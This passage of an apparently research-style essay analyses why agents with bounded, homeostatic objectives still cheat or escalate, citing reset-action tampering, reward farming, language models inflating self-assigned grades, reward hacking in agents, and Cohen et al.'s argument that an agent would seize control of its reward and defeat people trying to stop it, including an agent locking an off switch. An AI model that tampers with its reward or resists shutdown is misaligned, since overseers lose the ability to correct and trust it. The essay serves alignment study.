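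All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of these 79 runs, 77 still failed, and only 7 of those had partly learned to solve the task before getting worse.

Metoyer's explanation is that a near-random agent already gets most of the homeostatic reward. Pressing reset on one step in seven keeps all three needs low, so the agent can gain little more except by timing the presses better. Resetting also removes most of the hints' value. Without a reset, picking up the key for the first time earns at least 0.25. Ten steps after a reset, with needs growing by 1/160 per step, the same need has reached only 0.0625, and relieving it earns about 0.004.

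That would explain why the homeostatic reward stopped helping, but not why it did harm. In DoorKey with normalization on, agents with the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward raised this to 20 of 20, and adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1 of 20. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for resetting overwhelm the rare reward for reaching the goal. This is untested, and the runs without normalization can't settle it, because even agents with the task reward alone solved none of them.

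PPO's small bonus for acting unpredictably might also help keep the agent near random when the other rewards differ little between policies. Metoyer did not vary this bonus or use any other learning algorithm.

The designer specified a setpoint of zero for each of these agents' needs, and Metoyer explicitly makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards. The failure can therefore occur without a learned setpoint. Under current-setpoint scoring, an agent with a learned setpoint could also earn the same reward by moving the setpoint instead of its internal state, so an easy way to move the setpoint might cause the same collapse, though these experiments did not include one.

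### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a price from the agent's reward for each press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalization on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

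With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing reset, every run solved the task, although 7 of the 20 agents still pressed it at least once per episode on average. They also learned more slowly, succeeding in 60% of episodes averaged over training, compared with 90% for agents that had no reset action.

On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the experiments don't show whether one just above that threshold would stop a learner. A rough calculation suggests that a learner may need a larger penalty than an ideal agent does. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing on one step in seven throughout a long episode adds up to about 14 times the penalty for a single press. At 0.01 per press, the total is 0.14, which leaves a near-random agent with most of its homeostatic reward. At 0.1, the total is 1.4,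 nearly twice the most that resetting could earn, so random pressing becomes a clear loss that the agent can learn from.

Penalizing each press requires the designer to detect it. That was easy here because tampering was a single labeled action, but a designer who can identify tampering that reliably can often just remove the option. A penalty is more useful when the action also has legitimate uses. For example, a heating system may need to recalibrate its thermometer, and a small penalty would discourage it from doing so every minute.

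### Farming without the reset

Agents without a reset action sometimes cheated in another way, by farming, which means repeating a cycle of events in the world for the reward each repetition brings. In DoorKey, an agent could keep dropping the key and picking it up again, relieving its need to pick things up each time that need returned. Metoyer counted an agent as farming if it had not solved the task and averaged more than five rewarded repeats per episode.

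| Growth of needs per step | Farmers with normalization | Farmers without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 | Not tested |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 | Not tested |

Farming caused the agents a net loss of reward. When needs grew by 1/20 per step, farmers kept the need to pick things up fairly low, but their needs for new views and open doors rose almost to the maximum of 1. Those two needs alone brought the drive close to 2, well above the starting 0.75. Across the 200 test layouts, the farmers' average discounted return was −0.94, and no farming policy beat the best solving path on any layout.

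Comparison with an unbounded reward clarifies the role of normalization. Metoyer gave some agents a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door change, including repeats, and left normalization off. All 20 farmed the bonus, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. In DoorKey, agents without normalization farmed only when it increased their actual reward, while agents with normalization often farmed even when it reduced their actual reward.

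Turning normalization off is not a good remedy, however. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalization and in none without it, and turning it off did not prevent the collapse caused by the reset action. Normalization also doesn't always lead to farming. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but none of 80 runs ended in farming. Metoyer notes that they learned this task quickly, which may have left less time for the habit to take hold.

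### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down the expected results before most of the experiments. Grouped by subject, these predictions amount to 23 hypotheses, 9 of which failed. The prediction that the reset action would displace the task held in both environments. Several of the failed hypotheses were about why agents cheat.

One hypothesis was a formula that estimated how tempting farming would be from how much drive an agent would save by dropping and regrabbing the key. It predicted that lowering the discount factor to 0.95 would leave at most 2 farmers in 10 runs, but there were 7, as many as before. Another hypothesis was that agents start farming because they haven't yet found the goal. Metoyer tested it by starting agents in the goal room early in training, and 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start.

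A third failure was that needs that grow back did not speed up learning. Metoyer expected them to do so by creating urgency, but agents whose needs never grew back learned just as fast. The benefit of homeostatic reward therefore seems to have come from rewarding the agent once for the key and once for the door, which a designer could do without homeostasis.

Metoyer was also too pessimistic about pricing, expecting only 3 of 20 runs to solve the task at a price of 0.1. Farming did not spread to KeyCorridor, as Metoyer had predicted it would. A designer can therefore trust the warning about an easy reset more than any rule for predicting which agents will cheat. The tests covered two small tasks, and the times of the predictions are self-reported, so outsiders can't confirm when Metoyer made them.

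### Other signals that agents exploit

The noisy television is the closest parallel to the reset action. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a curiosity reward equal to their error in predicting what they would see next. In a nine-room maze with a reward at the far end, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

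Unlike homeostatic reward, this curiosity reward has no cap on its total, because a random channel stays surprising however long the agent watches. Watching can therefore be optimal for an agent driven only by curiosity. In the maze, whether watching is optimal depends on how the curiosity reward compares with the reward for reaching the goal, and Burda and colleagues don't work that out.

Later experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, gave agents an action that froze the world and showed them random observations. One kind of curious agent explored 90.9% of its world without this action and only 12.8% with it. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze in which agents could watch television at any time. Only one curiosity method did better than having no curiosity reward, scoring 0.9 against 0.85. As in DoorKey, a helpful signal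 often became worse than no signal once the agent could trigger it at will.

Even a television the agent can't control distracts it. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), agents with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the television room as agents trained by a different method, and their success rate fell by about 11%.

Better-designed signals reduce the problem. Hou and colleagues rewarded agents for improvements in their predictions, which random noise can't provide, and exploration fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%. Another approach trains several prediction models and rewards the agent when they disagree. In Hou and colleagues' test, exploration with this reward fell from 91.2% to 61.0%, although *CIG* (2026) describes such rewards as immune to the television by construction, since the models eventually agree about noise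 that none of them can predict. The models may take a while to agree, and the agent can waste many steps in the meantime.

A second comparison uses the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a "drug" to an eight-by-eight board. A seed gave 20 points and lengthened the snake by 1. The drug gave 30 points and lengthened it by 4 in one version, and gave 120 points and lengthened it by 8 in another. Agents in both versions ate slightly more drugs than seeds and scored lower than agents for which the drug did nothing.

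The board limits the total score. A snake that starts at length 4 has room to grow by 60, so it can earn at most 1,200 points from seeds. Filling the same space with the stronger drug would earn about 900, because the drug gives only 15 points per unit of length, so the drug is a poor choice by total score. But the agents had a discount factor of 0.9, which makes an endless supply of seeds spaced five steps apart worth only about 49 points. Taking 120 points immediately is probably optimal for them. The discounting may therefore have caused the "addiction" to the stronger drug, without any failure of learning.

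The experiment also doesn't confirm the theory behind it. Behzadan and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees addictive behavior and state that the stronger drug meets it, but the condition requires a certain quantity to exceed 60, and for that drug it is about 5.6. The agents might still become addicted, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In the third comparison, the exploit is certainly optimal. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to answer questions and then grade their own answers between 0 and 1. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news stories.

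When the model Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model trained on the external measure. The average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it did not affect the reward. A large part of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from letting the model set its own reward. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the grade exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 even when it was the reward.

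Each grade is at most 1, but the total grows with every round, so this bound is much weaker than the telescoping bound. Africa and Ting prove that the exploit is optimal whenever honest work earns less than 1 on average. If honest work earns at most 0.8, for example, the model gains at least 0.2 immediately by giving itself a perfect grade, and it loses nothing later because it can do the same in the next round.

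However, the model doesn't have to give up on the task to earn the reward, because a good answer with a grade of 1 earns the same reward as a bad one with that grade. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting's models behaved roughly as they were rewarded for behaving, whereas Metoyer's agents failed at a task even though success would still have increased their reward.

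Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, describe a similar learning failure in text versions of simple safety tests. Each test had a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe behavior. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two because the models were competent enough from the start to settle on a high-reward strategy before they discovered a safer one. Metoyer calls this the closest known parallel but notes that in at least one test, the exploit also earned more of the reward the models were trained on.

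## How a satiable objective regains unlimited pressure

Metoyer's agents found ways to make their needs look satisfied. An objective that can be satisfied can also fail in the opposite way, when the agent never stops pursuing it. The target may rise with each success, or the agent may keep trying to become more certain that it has met the target. The training method may magnify tiny differences in reward, or the trained agent may not act on the target it was given. Only the rising target requires a learned setpoint; the other failures can occur even when the designer fixed the setpoint at exactly the right level.

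### Targets that rise with success

An aspiration level is the outcome that an agent counts as good enough. Herbert Simon made the idea central to economics in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), using the example of someone selling a house. The seller settles on an acceptable price and takes an offer that meets it, without working out the best offer that might arrive. Simon suggested that the level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find.

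A simple version makes the aspiration level a, a running average of the agent's results, x:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + λ(xₜ − aₜ)

Suppose the agent aims a margin m above its aspiration level a and succeeds. Its result is a + m, so the aspiration level rises by λm, where λ is the learning rate, and so does the next target. With λ = 0.1 and m = 1, the target grows by 0.1 per step, or 100 in 1,000 steps, if the agent keeps succeeding. With no margin, the result equals the aspiration level, so the target stays fixed at any learning rate.

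A designer might add a margin as a safety buffer, but an agent that learns faster from good results than from bad ones can produce the same effect by accident. Suppose the agent has no margin and aims exactly at its aspiration level, and its results scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 1. If λ is 0.1 for good results and 0.05 for bad ones, the average rise per step is 0.1 × 0.4 and the average fall is 0.05 × 0.4. The target therefore climbs by about 0.02 per step, or 20 in 1,000 steps.

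The target stops rising if the agent reaches the limit of its abilities, but the agent remains under pressure. If the agent with a margin of 1 can achieve at most 50, its aspiration level approaches 50 and its target approaches 51, so it works as hard as it can forever and always falls short. In practice, this agent is hard to distinguish from a maximizer. If it can use its results to increase its abilities, as a company does by reinvesting its profits, the target starts rising again.

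Economists have studied learned aspirations mostly without a margin. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998), Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues analyzed two players in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who gets at least the aspired payoff repeats the same action. A player who gets less may switch, and a larger shortfall makes switching more likely. Aspirations follow past payoffs, with occasional small random shifts. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations move slowly enough and the shifts are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

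*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) studies a single learner who repeats actions that pay more than its aspiration level and avoids those that pay less. If the level is fixed too high, even the best action disappoints the learner, who keeps abandoning it. Letting the level adjust with experience can solve this problem, but it also creates a tendency toward probability matching. If one option pays off 70% of the time and the other pays off the remaining 30%, the learner tends to choose them in similar proportions, even though always choosing the first would pay more.

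Results from these two models support letting aspirations move, and in neither model does the aspiration rise without limit. But that is because payoffs in both models have a maximum, which an average of past payoffs can't exceed. If an agent keeps finding better results, its aspiration can keep rising.

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) examined why a learner might benefit from never being content. Their simulated agents received the ordinary reward for a task, adjusted by how it compared with what the agent had come to expect and with an aspiration level. The first comparison imitates the way people get used to good fortune. These agents learned faster than agents given the task reward alone and outperformed them in a wide range of environments, partly because their dissatisfaction drove them to explore. They were also less happy, as measured by the adjusted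 reward they received. They did worse when comparison was too strong or there were many similar options.

A designer could therefore select for dissatisfaction without intending to. If the designer's measure J counts only how much the agent gets done, an outer-loop search for setpoints would select a restless agent over a contented one.

Language models may also behave worse when they choose their own targets. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which language models played slot machines. The models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could decide both how much money to aim for and how much to bet. This comparison can't show how much of the increase came from choosing targets, because a model that can place larger bets can go bankrupt sooner whatever its target.

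A designer can slow or stop a rising target by removing the margin, making the aspiration level fall as fast as it rises, or anchoring the level to its starting value. With an anchor of strength κ, the level settles λm/κ above that value. If κ = 0.01, the target that would have grown by 100 in 1,000 steps eventually settles 10 above where it started. The anchor also keeps the margin from turning into permanent overwork if the agent can reach that target.

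### The pursuit of certainty

A fixed target avoids this escalation but leaves another reason to keep working. Suppose an agent must have 100 paperclips in a box and gains nothing from a 101st. It has counted 100, but it may have miscounted, and someone may take one tomorrow. The argument that it will never rest has five steps:

1. The agent prefers whatever makes it more probable that the target is met and stays met.
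2. That probability never quite reaches 1, because sensors can be wrong and later events can undo the result.
3. Some further action can always raise the probability a little, such as counting again or guarding the box.
4. These actions cost the agent nothing by its own measure.
5. The agent therefore always has a use for more time and resources.

People can take paperclips out of the box or switch the agent off, so the agent can raise the probability of success by reducing what people are able to do. This makes the agent dangerous as well as wasteful.

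Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) develop a version of this argument for learning agents in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two goals equally well, making the world go well and making the camera see a high number, because the two have always happened together. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would think of both goals, find it worthwhile to test which is right, and learn that controlling what the camera sees is enough to get high reward.

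This agent's reward cannot exceed 1 at any step, but the agent can still increase the probability of receiving 1 at every future step. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it would use all the energy it could get to protect its control of the reward. They accept that some of their assumptions are contestable. These include that the agent has no strong built-in bias toward the intended goal, that testing the two goals takes few resources, and that an agent with enough options can find a way to intervene and defeat people who try to stop it. The conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption, because a weak agent with the same incentive would waste electricity but could not defeat those people.

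A homeostatic agent has its own version of the incentive, which follows from a standard identity. If the internal state h varies, the average squared drive is

average of (s − h)² = (s − average h)² + variance of h

When the internal state is at the setpoint on average, the first term is zero, but the second is not. A house that averages 20 degrees and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an average drive of 0.25. A thicker wall or a second heater might cut the standard deviation to 0.05 and the average drive to 0.0025. The agent has reached its setpoint on average but can still reduce its average drive, and in a world with any randomness this remains true after every improvement.

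### Ways to make an agent stop

The most direct reply challenges the fourth premise by penalizing the agent for effort. Suppose an agent can eliminate the fluctuations in the house by working on them constantly, with a penalty of 0.01 per step and a discount factor of 0.99. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on which form of reward the designer chose.

| | Homeostatic reward | Penalty for the drive at every step |
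|---|---|---|
| Total gain from ending the fluctuations | 0.25 | 25 |
| Total price of the effort | 1 | 1 |
| Does the agent do it? | No | Yes |

The two rewards stop being equivalent once the designer adds a penalty for effort, because the homeostatic total includes each future deviation at only 1 − γ, or a hundredth, of its full size. A small effort penalty therefore restrains an agent with homeostatic reward much more than one with the per-step deviation penalty that Pihlakas recommends.

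A penalty on effort works well against a long series of small precautions, but badly against a single easy action that removes a large risk. If each recount of the paperclips cuts the remaining chance of an error by 90%, the gains shrink so quickly that even a tiny penalty stops the agent after a few recounts. But suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch off the heating for good and let the house cool to 10 degrees, where the drive is 100. The expected loss is about 1, so the agent will lock the switch if the penalty for doing so is 0.01.

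Tolerance bands have a similar limit. Suppose the drive is zero within one degree of the setpoint and, outside that band, equals the squared distance from its edge. Normally distributed fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees then produce an average drive of about 0.003, compared with 0.25 without the band. This removes nearly all the benefit of fine control. But the band gives no protection against an agent that tries to prevent deviations well outside it, which are the kind people are most likely to cause.

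*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* concedes that even an agent with bounded goals may have no natural limit on seeking guarantees against future risks. It warns that an AI with too strong a safety constraint might devote the universe's resources to verifying that it is safe, and proposes that safety checks should also have diminishing returns. It adds that nobody would build or fund an agent that was safe to that extent. That is a reasonable prediction about customers, but it doesn't help with an agent whose checking seems modest until it gains access to more resources. Diminishing returns alone also don't make an agent stop checking. It stops only when another check is worth less than something else it could do, which depends on the effort a check takes and the agent's competing needs.

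Another reply is to change the first premise so that the agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Such an agent is called a satisficer, though the term is also used for a maximizer with a capped utility, to which the argument about certainty applies in full. An agent that only needs to reach a threshold has no reason to improve on an acceptable plan, but it may still choose an extreme one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that building or becoming a maximizer may be an easy way to reach the threshold.

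*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, describes agents designed to avoid both problems. These agents aim for a range of expected outcomes. If the goal is a probability of success, the designer sets the range clearly below 100%. An agent told to succeed with a probability between 95% and 97% gains nothing from a plan that raises the probability to 99.99%, and that plan isn't acceptable by itself.

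Such an agent meets its goal by dividing it up as it goes. Suppose the goal is an expected total of 10 paperclips. The agent can achieve any expected total from 0 to 8 by going to one workshop, or from 6 to 20 by going to another. It might toss a coin to choose between them, aiming for 7 at the first and 13 at the second. The average is 10, and the agent can meet either new goal without pushing its abilities to the limit. It then divides the new goal in the same way at the next step.

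Giving the agent a target average removes maximization from its main goal, but an extreme plan can still meet that average. An agent that must succeed 96% of the time could toss a weighted coin, build a maximizer if it came up heads, and do nothing otherwise. Much of the safety depends on the separate criteria for choosing among acceptable plans, such as how much power a plan would give the agent. The designer also has to choose a modest goal. An agent that aims for exactly a trillion paperclips doesn't maximize anything, but people would still have good reason to stop it, and the agent might foresee that.

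None of this requires a learned setpoint, but learning adds another source of uncertainty. If an agent holds the temperature at its best estimate of what residents want, its expected drive includes the variance of that estimate. If residents' answers are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the variance is 0.04 after 100 answers and 0.0004 after 10,000. Because the variance never reaches zero, the agent always has a small reason to ask again. A penalty for bothering people would stop the questions well before 10,000.

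### Full-strength training on tiny differences

So far, the pressure has come from what the agent gains by acting. Pressure can also come from the training algorithm. Developers often train language models by having the model write several answers to the same prompt, scoring each one, and making the better answers more likely. The method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), called group relative policy optimization or GRPO, scores an answer by comparing it with the rest of its group:

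advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly the algorithm pushes the model toward or away from an answer. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the rewards' scale, as two groups of four answers show.

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.9925 | 0.0043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
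| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 25 | 43.3 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the first group, every answer is within 1% of the maximum, and a designer would probably consider the objective satisfied. In the second, three answers are worthless. The algorithm pushes the model equally hard in both cases. The reward is still capped, but the training pressure no longer fades as the reward approaches the cap.

Normalizing rewards within each group also undoes the balancing that a squared drive provides. Suppose an agent is 10 units short of food and 0.1 units short of water. A unit of food earns 100 − 81, or 19, while closing the gap in water earns 0.01, so the reward for food is 1,900 times as large. If the algorithm groups attempts by need and one attempt in four succeeds in each group, both successful attempts get an advantage of 1.73, and training reinforces relieving slight thirst as strongly as relieving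 serious hunger.

A further effect concerns the penalty that developers often apply to keep a model close to its starting behavior. In GRPO, this penalty is separate from the normalized rewards. If σ is the group standard deviation, β the strength of the penalty and K the model's distance from its starting behavior, training roughly maximizes

(average reward)/σ − βK

Multiplying by σ gives average reward − βσK. As the objective approaches satisfaction, the answers become equally good, so σ shrinks and the penalty, measured in units of reward, shrinks with it. In the first group of the table, the penalty is 10,000 times smaller than in the second.

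The pressure stops if all four answers receive exactly the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. A program that marks answers right or wrong often produces such ties, but a learned reward model almost never does, because it scores answers on a continuous scale. Random differences among the scores mostly cancel out over many groups, but consistent differences do not. If a reward model scores longer answers 0.001 higher than equally good shorter ones, normalization makes the push toward length as strong as it would be if the difference were large.

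*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) recommends leaving out the division by the standard deviation, because it gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Leaving it out restores the differences in scale between groups, but it may not make training fade as every objective approaches satisfaction, because widely used optimizers such as Adam also divide each update by the typical size of recent ones.

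A designer can keep the division and add a constant to the standard deviation, larger than the tiny one programs usually add to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the largest advantage in the first group from 1.73 to 0.07 and leave the second group almost unchanged. The designer could also count every reward above 0.95 as 1 before normalizing, which would make all the rewards in the first group equal. Either way, the designer must judge which differences matter, and is therefore again specifying how much is enough.

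In Metoyer's experiments, a related kind of normalization coincided with farming that reduced the agents' reward. This shows that rescaling can affect what an agent learns as well as how fast it learns. The arithmetic applies to any setpoint, specified or learned.

### Learned thresholds for language models

Several researchers have tried to find out how much reward is enough for a language model. In an early example, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small dialogue model on a combination of automatic scores. Each score tracked quality only up to a point, beyond which higher scores went with worse answers. These points depended on how the scores were correlated, so a threshold that is right for one score alone may be wrong when the designer combines it with another.

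Their method aims for the threshold instead of the highest score. Each score has a weight, w, which changes during training. In a simplified form, with θ as the threshold and η as the speed of adjustment,

new w = old w + η(θ − score)

While the score is below the threshold, its weight grows and training pushes harder to raise it. Once the score passes the threshold, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. This is very close to a homeostatic objective. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the right thresholds during a single training run. The search kept the thresholds that gave the best results on a separate measure of quality, so it could only be as good as that measure.

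If the threshold is out of reach, the update rule keeps increasing the weight. For example, if the score stays 0.5 below the threshold and η is 0.01, the weight grows by 5 every 1,000 steps. The objective is formally satiable, but the pressure on the model has no limit unless the designer caps the weight. A search that sets the threshold slightly too high could therefore do more damage than one that sets it slightly too low.

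*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while a model generates text, without changing its training. In one setup, the method makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping their expected harmlessness score above a minimum. To choose that minimum, the researchers generated answers with an ordinary language model and scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so −12 could serve as the threshold. As the method chooses each piece of text, it estimates how heavily to weight the harmlessness score to keep the answer above the threshold. Its answers won or tied on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, more often than those of the best existing method, by a margin of 22.3%.

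This threshold is learned from data and then frozen, so the model can't move it while answering. But the evidence for −12 comes from answers that weren't selected for helpfulness. The method searches for helpful answers that score just well enough on harmlessness. These may include more cases where the reward model is wrong, so the 90% rate among ordinary answers may not hold for them. The threshold also applies to the expected score, so individual answers can fall below it.

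Helpfulness, meanwhile, has no threshold. A penalty for straying from the original model limits the search, but within that limit the method still maximizes helpfulness. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* calls this approach satisficing, after Simon, and compares it to people who pursue a main goal while keeping other things acceptable. But the objective as a whole remains insatiable because its helpfulness part is.

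### When a language model ignores the target

Even a perfect threshold helps only if the trained model acts on it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could keep quantities near a target through 100 rounds of text. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each on every task. In the homeostasis tasks, the model chose how much to consume each round, which raised the level of the quantity. Random changes moved the level up or down, and the model could lower it only by waiting. The model saw its current state, its rewards and the full history of the run.

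The models largely succeeded with a single target. With two independent targets, both models sometimes drove one level far above its target and kept raising it. The targets didn't compete for resources, so the models only had to do the same simple task twice. Here are three of GPT-4o mini's failures on this task.

| Run | Round in which the runaway began | Excess over the target after 100 rounds |
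|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 131 |
| 4 | 42 | 227 |
| 6 | 8 | 10,978 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose such runs to illustrate the kinds of failure and did not report overall failure rates, so the experiment shows that these runaways occur but not how common they are. Pihlakas and colleagues add that a model that starts to fail usually doesn't recover.

The reward combined a homeostatic penalty with a bonus for consumption. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, and the penalty began only when the level was more than 10 from its target, at 10 points per unit of distance. The instructions also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards". A model that took this literally would have held the level near the top of the permitted range, consuming about 10 extra units once. Beyond that range, another unit earned 1 point immediately but lost 10 points in every later round that the level stayed too high.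 The bonus may have encouraged the models to overshoot, but it can't justify an excess of 10,978.

The failures are also odd for a maximizer, which could have asked for a million units in the first round because food was unlimited in this task. In run 6, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units in round 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and, with some interruptions, reached 325 by round 99. This looks more like continuing a number sequence than trying to eat as much as possible.

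Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this kind of self-imitation among several possible causes. They also suggest that the models may fall back on maximizing when uncertain, that their training may have added up different rewards in a way that favors pursuing only one, or that long repetition may shift their internal states. A later abstract of *BioBlue* emphasizes self-imitation most but doesn't explain why it causes runaways only when there is more than one objective. Running out of context is an unlikely explanation, because the failures began when the models had filled only a small part of their context windows.

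Another task had no fixed target but gave diminishing returns. A model could divide up to 10 units per round between two stores. Each addition brought less reward as a store grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first store in every round from the 11th onward, finishing with 1,076 in the first store and 154 in the second. By the published formulas, its harvests were worth about 254 points, compared with about 337 for an even split of the same total. The imbalance penalties in those 90 rounds came to more than 21,000 points. The growing penalties were visible to the model, but it did not change its allocation. A hint in the instructions about balancing the stores improved results, but some runs still failed.

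The models erred in opposite directions when the task was to harvest a crop that regrew faster if more of it was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, while GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum and then harvested too little, often repeating the same few amounts. Self-imitation, in which a model copies its own earlier actions, explains this at least as well as a hidden drive to maximize does. If self-imitation is the cause, the models' bounded objective stopped controlling their behavior rather than becoming unlimited.

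Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have appeared since, so we can infer little from these results about how often a current model would fail. But a short test isn't enough, because a model that regulates well for 40 rounds may still start maximizing without limit in the next 60.

Pihlakas has also tested agents in small grid worlds, where they have to walk to their food. In the simplest world, more food is always better. In another, the score penalizes both too little and too much food, and a third adds drink. The learning agents trained for about a million steps, and the layout changed between episodes. The table shows average scores, using the best of three network designs for each learning algorithm. Like PPO, DQN and A2C are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

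| Agent | Unlimited food | Food homeostasis | Food and drink homeostasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 |
| GPT-4o mini, one run | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The handwritten rules show that an agent can do well in all three worlds. DQN and GPT-4o mini matched the rules when more food was always better, but did no better than random actions when they had to stop at the right amount. When the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best DQN agents improved to −72.91 on food homeostasis, still a very poor score.

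The scores suggest that some of the agents may have starved rather than overeaten. GPT-4o mini's score with two needs is exactly twice its score with one. Two A2C designs got the same pair of scores, −92.75 and −185.50, when the layout was fixed. Agents that never eat or drink would produce this pattern, because their deficits grow in the same way in every episode. Agents that overeat have to find the food first, and the time that takes varies with the layout. The averages combine the penalties for too little and too much. Reporting the two penalties separately would show whether the agents had regained an unlimited appetite or had failed to learn to eat.

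Pihlakas also reports that some DQN agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. *BioBlue* ran each language model ten times on each task, and a failure that rare has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten trials.

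## Quantilizers with a learned base distribution

A setpoint limits how much of something an agent pursues, but not how hard the agent searches for ways to get it. A quantilizer limits the search. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action and which the designer considers acceptably safe. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

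MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market. A maximizer looks for the most profitable plan, even if that plan crashes the market. If the base distribution consists of plans that human fund managers would write, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the most profitable tenth of those plans. With q = 1 it imitates the managers, and as q approaches zero it picks the most profitable plan any of them might write.

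### Why expected harm has a ceiling

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1, which means dividing them by q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

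expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm under the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the people it is modeled on. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 does 100 units of harm and the rest do none. The managers' expected harm is 0.1. In the worst case, every harmful plan ranks in the top tenth, so the quantilizer picks a harmful plan in one decision out of 100 on average. Its expected harm is then 1, ten times the managers'. If a harmful plan ranks first, a maximizer does 100 units of harm every time.

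Taylor also showed that no other design with this guarantee does better at its goal. A design that picked some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does would break the guarantee if all the harm lay in that action. The best design within this limit starts with the top-ranked action and works down, giving each action as much probability as the limit allows until all the probability is assigned, which is what a quantilizer does.

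### Limiting the search instead of the goal

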